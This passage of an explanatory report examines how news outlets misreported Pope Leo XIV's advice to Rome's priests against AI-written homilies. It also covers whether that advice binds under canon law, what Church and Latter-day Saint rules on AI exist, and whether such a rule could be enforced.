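Of the 28 headlines, only L'Unione Sarda's mentioned that Leo was addressing Rome's priests. At least six of the stories opened by saying he had addressed or cautioned "Catholic priests". Most of those six named the Diocese of Rome a sentence or two later, so a careful reader could work out which priests he meant. But *Pope Leo XIV warns priests against using AI for sermons*, from TNX Africa in Kenya, called the audience only "church leaders". IBTimes UK said the instruction could change how parishes prepare sermons for the world's 1.4 billion Catholics.

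This was an easy mistake to make because many readers don't know that the pope is also the bishop of Rome, so they can read "clergy of the Diocese of Rome" as a description of where the meeting took place. Leo's reasons also apply equally to priests elsewhere. The mistake matters mainly because a bishop's authority over his own priests differs from a pope's authority over everyone else's.

Several outlets also misunderstood the closed meeting. Cernuzio had written that the contents "were released the next day". In March, GMX's *Pope Leo XIV implores Catholic priests not to use AI* said the details were "unsealed", which suggests a court had kept them secret. Vaa's story for the Samoa Observer is nearly the same as GMX's but says the details "surfaced", which sounds like a leak. CP24 made the closed meeting sound public by calling it an "open dialogue", a phrase that probably also comes from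 Cernuzio, who had called the conversation "open and sincere", meaning frank.

### "Use your brains more"

According to GMX, Leo urged the priests to "use your brains more". The transcript has no such sentence. The words can be traced back in three steps:

1. On 20 February, Mancini quoted an unnamed priest, who said that the pope had "invited us to use our brains more" and not AI. The priest was summarising from memory.
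2. By 26 February, PC Gamer had quoted this passage in full and correctly credited the priest. But it went on to comment, "As AI dunks go, 'use your brains more' is certainly a good one." With "our" changed to "your", the priest's summary now looked like something the pope had said to him.
3. In March, GMX gave the four words as the pope's own and left the priest out.

GMX may have taken the phrase from PC Gamer, either directly or through another outlet. Vaa dropped the quotation marks but still told Samoan readers that the pope had urged his fellow ministers to use their brains more. *Pope Leo XIV Urges Priests to Shun AI for Sermons*, from the digest Particle News, also printed the phrase as a quotation from Leo.

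The invented quotation is close to what Leo meant, which helps explain why nobody stopped it from spreading. But Leo asked for only "a little" exercise, whereas the "more" in the invented quotation insultingly implies that the priests weren't using their brains enough.

Other reports made the same mistake of quoting another writer's paraphrase as Leo's own words. Wilkins paraphrased the TikTok remark as a warning against treating followers and likes "as authentic spiritual connection". *'Resist The Temptation'*, from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, quotes Leo as saying that an illusion on TikTok "can't replace an authentic spiritual connection". NDTV also took the remark as a warning about watching TikTok, though Leo was talking about priests who post there. IBTimes UK quoted Leo as saying that it is an illusion "to think one is offering oneself", a phrase that Cernuzio had written outside his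 quotation marks. UNN even included Cernuzio's linking word "Moreover" in its quotation from the pope.

Moeed went furthest, putting a "clear message to Catholic priests" in quotation marks: "Do not rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to write sermons." This wording doesn't seem to come from an earlier paraphrase. It is a reasonable summary of the advice, but the quotation marks present it as a direct command from Leo, who never used those words.

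### The Next Web's argument

The Next Web's opinion piece begins accurately by saying that the pope "advised priests of his diocese". It then calls the advice an "instruction" in the same sentence, a "directive" two paragraphs later, and "the recent papal ban on AI-generated homilies" halfway through. The article cites no new fact to justify the stronger words.

The Next Web mainly argues that the ban "reveals more anxiety than theology". It says the Church absorbed printing, radio and television, and that the Second Vatican Council responded to new media with a call to engage wisely, whereas the ban "feels reactive". The Vatican also lets AI translate the liturgy, so the ban looks oddly narrow. The Next Web suspects that the Church is protecting its authority at a time when people sometimes trust machines more readily than institutions. It also sees irony in an institution whose monasteries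 once preserved texts now worrying about a tool that could "democratize access" to them.

The columnist's argument depends heavily on the word "ban". If the Vatican had issued a policy on homilies, it would be fair to ask why it came now, why it covered so little and how it fitted with the translation system. But the pope made an invitation, in one sentence of an answer about parish life. It is less fair to expect that sentence to address those questions, and odd to compare it with a decree that a council of bishops debated and voted on.

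The suspicion about authority doesn't fit this remark well, though it is a plausible guess about some people in the Vatican, since surveys find that some Christians trust spiritual advice from AI. Leo didn't restrict anyone's access to AI, and a parishioner can still ask a chatbot about Sunday's Gospel. A Church that mainly wanted to control the message might prefer its priests to read out approved texts, as the Church of England required of some clergy in 1547. Leo wanted priests to think for themselves and speak from their own experience, which makes the message harder to control.

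Even if Leo was anxious, that wouldn't make his reasons bad. The Next Web more or less accepts one of them. It grants that faith is more than information and that a homily is "an act of presence", and near the end it calls the idea that faith happens in flesh and blood "a defensible theological claim". This is hard to reconcile with the line about anxiety under the headline, which an editor may have written.

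### Beside real prohibitions

The remark returned to the news on 24 April in Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026), an article about the Vatican's efforts to regulate AI and combat fakes. It reported that Leo had "told priests not to use AI to write homilies", citing the National Catholic Reporter. A few lines later, it mentioned Vatican City's formal guidelines, which do prohibit some uses of AI, such as those that manipulate or discriminate against people.

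Axios did not call the homily advice a ban, but readers could easily have assumed it was one of the prohibitions. eWeek's *Vatican Moves to Police AI as Deepfakes Fuel 'Crisis of Truth'* (2026) strengthened that impression three days later. It drew on Axios and discussed the guidelines under a heading that began "Clear rules". It then gave the homily remark as evidence that the Vatican's guidance "extends into daily practice within the Church itself". However, its wording was softer than Axios's, as it said Leo told priests not to "rely on" AI.

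### "Responsible AI use in homilies"

"Rely on" can instead make the advice seem too weak, because a priest can use a tool without relying on it. Loreto wrote of "overrelying" on AI. Digital Watch's *Pope Leo XIV calls for responsible AI use in homilies* changes the advice most, describing the pope as asking for "responsible and discerning use" of AI in ministry.

The likely source is Gajitos's Gulf News story, *AI cannot share faith*. It called the remark "a strong message on the responsible use of technology" and said that Leo had not rejected technology but had called for "vigilance and discernment". It also reported that Leo stressed that a homily is more than "well-structured text", which is not in the transcript. Digital Watch uses almost the same phrase, "structured text", and also mentions responsibility and discernment.

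Leo didn't use the word "vigilance" in his answer either. Cernuzio used it to introduce the remark, and it then appeared in both lenient and strict versions of the story. Gajitos paired it with "discernment", which suggests judging each use of AI on its merits. UNN put it in quotation marks under a headline about the pope forbidding AI.

These gentler reports had some basis in Leo's wider views. In *Pope Leo*, an opinion piece for The American Spectator, Kengor argued that this pope is "certainly not against AI" and wants people to use their brains first. That fairly describes many of Leo's speeches. But Digital Watch applied this general view to the one use that Leo had advised against. Taken literally, its headline means that priests may prepare homilies with AI as long as they do it responsibly. Many Catholics who write about preaching believe that, but Leo did not say it to the priests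 of Rome.

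## Whether the remark binds priests, and what rules exist

Leo's remark created no legal duty for priests, in Rome or anywhere else. He could create one, but not by answering a question at a meeting.

### Laws, teachings and exhortations

Under canon law, the Catholic Church's legal system, a law exists only once the lawmaker promulgates it, or formally publishes it as law. The pope normally does this in the Vatican's official gazette, and the law usually takes effect three months later. A bishop can also give a binding order to an individual priest, but he is supposed to put it in writing.

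A formal teaching concerns what Catholics should believe about faith and morals. According to the Second Vatican Council, people can judge how much weight a pope intends a teaching to have from the kind of document he uses, how often he repeats the point and how he words it. An encyclical carries much more weight than an answer to a question from the audience.

Leo's remark was an exhortation, which encourages priests not to write homilies with AI but leaves the decision to them. (Apostolic exhortations, such as Francis's *Evangelii Gaudium*, are long published documents with much more authority than a spoken exhortation.) Leo said "I invite you" in passing, and the Vatican released his words as part of a conversation. The gazette later carried his opening speech, which didn't mention AI.

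Leo's reasons probably carry more weight as teaching than the advice itself, because he made similar points in his January message and his encyclical but seems to have applied them to homilies only once.

A Roman priest who used ChatGPT for his homily the next Sunday broke no rule, though he owed it to his bishop, the pope, to think seriously about the advice first. Canon law requires restrictions on people's freedom to be interpreted narrowly, so it would be odd to read "invite" as a prohibition. A priest in the hall might still have heard an order, because priests promise at ordination to obey their bishop, and a bishop who decides who gets which parish may not need to give an explicit order.

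### What canon law requires of a preacher

The chapter on preaching in the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* has eleven canons, or numbered articles. Canon 767 allows only a priest or deacon to give the homily, which it treats as part of the liturgy, the Church's official worship. Over the course of the year, he must explain "the mysteries of faith and the norms of Christian life" from scripture. Canon 769 adds that preachers must adapt Christian doctrine to their listeners' condition and the needs of the times.

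None of the eleven canons covers who writes the text. A priest who reads out a chatbot's draft is still the one giving the homily, so he seems to comply with canon 767, as medieval priests would have when they read from a printed collection. A homily that would suit any parish in the world may fall short of canon 769, whether a chatbot or the priest wrote it.

Canon 762 does not forbid priests to read out homilies written by AI. It says people may rightly expect to hear the word of God "from the mouth of priests", and a priest who reads out an AI's text is still the one speaking.

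If a machine preached the homily at Mass, as one preached at the Lutheran service in Fürth, it would clearly break canon 767, and the local bishop couldn't make an exception. Adoremus, an American publication on Catholic worship, quotes a US norm under which a bishop "may never dispense" from the rule that reserves the homily to clergy. The norm, which relies on an official interpretation from 1987, was meant to stop lay people from preaching the homily, but it would be hard to argue that a machine may do so when a baptised lay Catholic may not.

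Bishops have the power to make a rule about AI, because canon 772 requires everyone who preaches to follow the norms of the diocesan bishop. Under canon 764, priests and deacons may preach everywhere unless the competent authority, usually their bishop, has restricted or withdrawn their permission. The Diocese of Oakland's *Lay Preaching* (2024), for example, quotes canon 772 and then lists the diocese's own norms, the first of which is that only a priest or deacon with permission to preach may give the homily. A bishop could add a sentence about AI to a list like this.

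Canon 772 also requires anyone who gives a radio or television talk on Christian doctrine to follow the rules set by the national conference of bishops. This requirement concerns broadcasting rather than the preparation Leo was addressing, but it shows that the Church has been willing to legislate when new media affected preaching.

### What Leo could order

As bishop of Rome, Leo could use canon 772 to issue a norm for his diocese. It would apply to anyone who preaches there, including visiting priests. He could, for instance, forbid AI drafts or require priests to disclose them.

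A rule for priests everywhere would need a law for the whole Church, which Leo can also make on his own authority. Popes sometimes make very small changes to the Code. In February 2022, Francis amended canon 775 so that a national catechism needs the Vatican's "confirmation", rather than its "approval", before a bishops' conference can issue it. The same letter amended the separate code for the Eastern Catholic Churches, which Leo would also have to amend if he wanted a rule on AI to cover all Catholic clergy.

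The Pillar, an American Catholic news site, considered in 2026 how Leo might regulate AI in the Church. It pointed out that Leo, who urges politicians to regulate AI, is a lawmaker himself. It found no sign so far that he was considering a change to canon law, but thought some dioceses were probably hoping for one. Universal rules would give them a framework and support local policies that some Catholics might dislike.

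According to The Pillar, many Catholics consider AI-generated sacred images, hymn texts and above all preaching the most pressing issue, although Leo's encyclical doesn't raise it. The site wrote that a growing number of Catholics had told it about homilies with "the distinctive rhetorical patois of AI-generated text". It gave no figure, and nobody seems to have checked whether those priests had used AI. The complaints show that some parishioners now listen for signs of AI, so a priest's reputation could suffer even if he wrote every word.

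The Pillar suggested that Leo could amend the Code's section on teaching to require that the "principal author" of a homily be human, on the ground that preaching is something only people do. This rule would be more lenient than Leo's advice because it would let priests use AI for research, editing and probably outlining, as long as a person did most of the writing.

The wording has two problems. "Principal" could refer to the words or the ideas, so it is unclear whether a priest could have AI write up two pages of his own notes. The rule would also require only a human author, who needn't be the priest. He could buy a homily from a publisher and read it out unchanged, which would show his parishioners no more of his faith than a chatbot's draft would. A rule based on Leo's second reason would have to say that the preacher himself should be the principal author, but that would also restrict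 preaching other people's homilies, which the Church has tolerated since Augustine.

The Pillar's other proposals concern Church offices more than preaching. It suggested that Leo could require some regular disclosure of AI use in Church documents and decide whether Church employees may refuse to work with AI. It also saw a need for rules on AI in Church courts, where overworked staff write at length about marriage cases.

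### Vatican City's guidelines

The Vatican has binding rules on AI, which some news reports mentioned alongside Leo's remark. They come from the government of Vatican City State, the tiny country the pope heads. The government says its guidelines took effect by decree on 1 January 2025, under Pope Francis, and that laws will follow. A five-member commission drawn from legal, telecommunications and security officials will draft those laws, according to Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

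The 13-page decree consists of general principles, guidelines for particular offices and a list of prohibitions, according to USCCB's *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place*. The banned uses include systems that people with disabilities can't use and subliminal manipulation that harms people, according to The Pillar. The rule for judges is the most relevant to homilies. They may use AI for research and to organise their work, but only a magistrate may interpret the law. A similar rule for preachers would let a priest look up Deuteronomy with a chatbot but require him to write the homily himself.

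But the guidelines don't apply to preachers in Rome's parishes, which belong to the Diocese of Rome and are nearly all in Italy. Catholic World Report's *A look at Vatican City's new artificial intelligence law* (2025) explains that the guidelines cover Vatican state institutions and not the whole Roman Curia, the pope's central administration. The Pillar expects the eventual laws to affect the Vatican's museums, health service, courts, police and firefighters, among others.

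### Bishops' conferences and dioceses

The nearest thing to a Catholic rule on AI and homilies comes from Austria. Meeting in Salzburg in November 2026, the Austrian bishops adopted a framework under which AI use in sacraments, preaching, liturgy or pastoral care "may only be supportive". Catholic World Report's *Austrian bishops adopt first rules for AI in the Church* (2026) reports that a working group led by Bishop Hermann Glettler of Innsbruck had been studying the subject for a year. The rules take effect once the bishops' conference publishes them in its gazette.

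The bishops' German statement, in Kathpress' *Pfarrgemeinderatswahlen, KI-Regeln, Lebensschutz, Familien, Klimaschutz, Personalia*, uses *Verkündigung* where the English report has "preaching". The German word means "proclamation" and can include religious instruction as well as homilies. The framework also forbids replacing human relationships, pastoral conversations, community or rituals with AI. That list doesn't include writing a homily, so whether a priest may use AI to write one depends largely on what "supportive" means. He could argue that an AI draft supports him because he preaches it himself. Each of Austria's eleven dioceses must appoint someone responsible for AI, and these officers may have to answer that argument.

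In the United States, individual dioceses have written their own policies. The Pillar compared five of them in the summer of 2026 and reported no clause on homilies in any. The Archdiocese of Seattle's *Archdiocesan AI Policy* (2026) doesn't mention homilies either, though it does mention theological research by clergy. Several of the policies would nonetheless affect a priest who followed them when preparing one:

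| Diocese | Some permitted uses | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| Biloxi | Proofreading, summarising and preliminary research, if a supervisor authorises it | No AI first drafts; a label showing how AI was used |
| Denver | Brainstorming, summarising research, drafting emails and lesson plans | No relying on AI for "moral, pastoral, or theological decisions" |
| Los Angeles | Assistance "in work and ministry" | The user must check accuracy; no replacing human discernment |
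| Orange | Liturgical planning and materials for teaching the faith | No AI decisions on moral, ethical or theological questions |
| Seattle | Theological research with Magisterium AI | A qualified person must review the results; no substitute for clergy judgment |

Biloxi's ban on AI-written first drafts is stricter than anything in the Austrian framework. It took effect at the start of 2026, weeks before Leo spoke. If it covers homilies, a priest there may not ask AI for a first draft, and he would have to tell his congregation if AI had summarised a commentary for him. But the policy governs diocesan employees who report to a supervisor, so it may have been written for office staff.

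The Archdiocese of Los Angeles' *Artificial Intelligence and the Use of Generative AI* applies to everyone who works, volunteers or ministers there, so it covers clergy. A priest under it could apparently preach an AI draft if he checked it carefully and had used his own judgment. In Seattle, parish staff must get local approval before they use any AI tool, but the parish priest himself may be the one who approves it.

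Los Angeles revised its policy in August 2026. A long endnote collects what Francis and Leo have said about AI, up to and including the encyclical, but leaves out Leo's remark on homilies. Seattle's policy is from April, two months after the remark, and doesn't mention it either. These dioceses evidently did not treat the advice as a rule they had to pass on.

Other Church authorities have started with other AI issues. Narjara, in *Brazil archbishop establishes rules for use of AI in archdiocesan communications*, reports that the archbishop of Aracaju addressed his guidelines to priests and deacons, among others. They require AI content to be truthful about a person's appearance, voice and statements. In November, Bishop Oscar Cantú updated the US bishops on their AI task force's talks with technology companies and its plans for Catholic education and public policy, according to Catholic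 World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church's efforts to address AI* (2026).

### The Latter-day Saints spoke first

IBTimes UK claimed that Leo's remarks were the first time a major religious leader had given "a direct, practical instruction on AI use in worship". This is wrong, because leaders of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, had already given similar instructions. The church has nearly 18 million members, according to Deseret News (2026), a newspaper it owns. Its local congregations have no professional preachers. Ordinary members take turns giving talks at the weekly service, called sacrament meeting, so the church's guidance on AI has to cover far more people than the clergy.

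Gerrit W. Gong belongs to the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, one of the highest governing bodies of the Latter-day Saint church. On 19 August 2025, he told an audience at Brigham Young University that members "will not grow spiritually" if they let AI write their sacrament meeting talks, according to KSL's *Elder Gerrit W. Gong warns against letting AI lead to laziness*.

Gong gave his most direct instruction on 5 November 2025, fifteen weeks before Leo met Rome's priests. He said that the church asked speakers at its general conference, where its leaders address members worldwide, not to have AI write either "initial drafts or final versions" of their talks. Deseret News (2025) notes that he set no such rule for ordinary members.

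The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published guidance on AI in its official handbook on 16 December 2025. *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text. According to the handbook, a divinely inspired talk takes "individual work and spiritual guidance" that AI cannot replace. The handbook allows AI for research, editing, translation and similar tasks.

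IBTimes UK could defend its claim by counting only the heads of very large religions, since Gong doesn't lead his church and there are roughly 1.4 billion Catholics. But Gong's request was more of an instruction than Leo's, because it applied to a definite group of speakers, distinguished drafting from other uses, and came from the body that runs the event.

The reasoning is similar in the two churches. Leo gave effort and faith as two separate reasons, while Gong connected them by saying that AI can replace neither divine inspiration "nor the individual work that invites it". For Gong, the work is part of how a speaker receives something worth saying, which better explains why the speaker couldn't just exercise his mind in some other way.

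Many Latter-day Saints think it is appropriate to use AI to prepare a talk or lesson. At the conference where Gong spoke in November, Matthew Miles and Peter Cardon presented a survey that divided members into three groups by how they use AI. The share who thought this use appropriate ranged from 48% to 80% across the groups, though they may have been thinking of research, which the handbook permits. By then, users had held 900,000 conversations with LDSBot, an independent chatbot about the church, and its creator classified 17% of the questions under talks and lessons.

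### Could anyone enforce a rule?

A bishop who forbade AI-written homilies would first need to find out who was breaking the rule, and he usually has no text to examine. Priests don't submit homilies for approval, and many speak from notes or from memory, so someone would have to record and transcribe the homilies.

Software that claims to detect AI writing would then have to be very accurate. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, six months after releasing it, because it was wrong too often. Detectors have improved since, but so have the models. A priest can also make AI use harder to detect by rewriting a draft in his own words or having AI imitate his old homilies.

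Even a fairly good AI detector would wrongly flag many priests. If 20 of a diocese's 200 priests preached AI-written homilies, a detector that caught 90% of AI texts but also flagged 5% of human ones would flag 18 priests correctly and 9 wrongly on one Sunday. A third of those flagged would not have used AI. If the detector's mistakes were random, a priest who never used AI would have about a 93% chance of being flagged at least once in a year of Sundays. A bishop could hardly withdraw a priest's permission to preach on that evidence.

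Parishioners who think they recognise AI are unlikely to do better. They have heard the homily only once, and some preachers used neat contrasts and lists of three long before chatbots existed.

Los Angeles instead monitors the tools. Its policy requires people to log in with a work email address, and allows the archdiocese to record what they type and what the AI produces, and to label the output. This could catch a priest who uses his parish account, but not one who uses his own account on his own phone. A priest who knows the archdiocese may read his prompts has a reason to use his own account.

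The Church already has many rules that it can't check whether priests follow. Nobody else knows whether a priest has recited the breviary, and canon law makes the parish priest responsible for ensuring that the rules on homilies are followed in his church. A ban on AI drafts would work the same way. Careless priests could ignore it with little risk, but conscientious ones would obey it, including some who now feel free to disregard the pope's advice.

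A duty to disclose AI drafts would be just as hard to check, but it would make concealment plainly dishonest, whereas now a priest who says nothing can tell himself that nobody asked. A bishop could also ask his priests how they prepare. A priest who had worked on the passage all week could explain why he chose his theme and what he had left out, which would probably be hard for someone who had printed a homily that morning.
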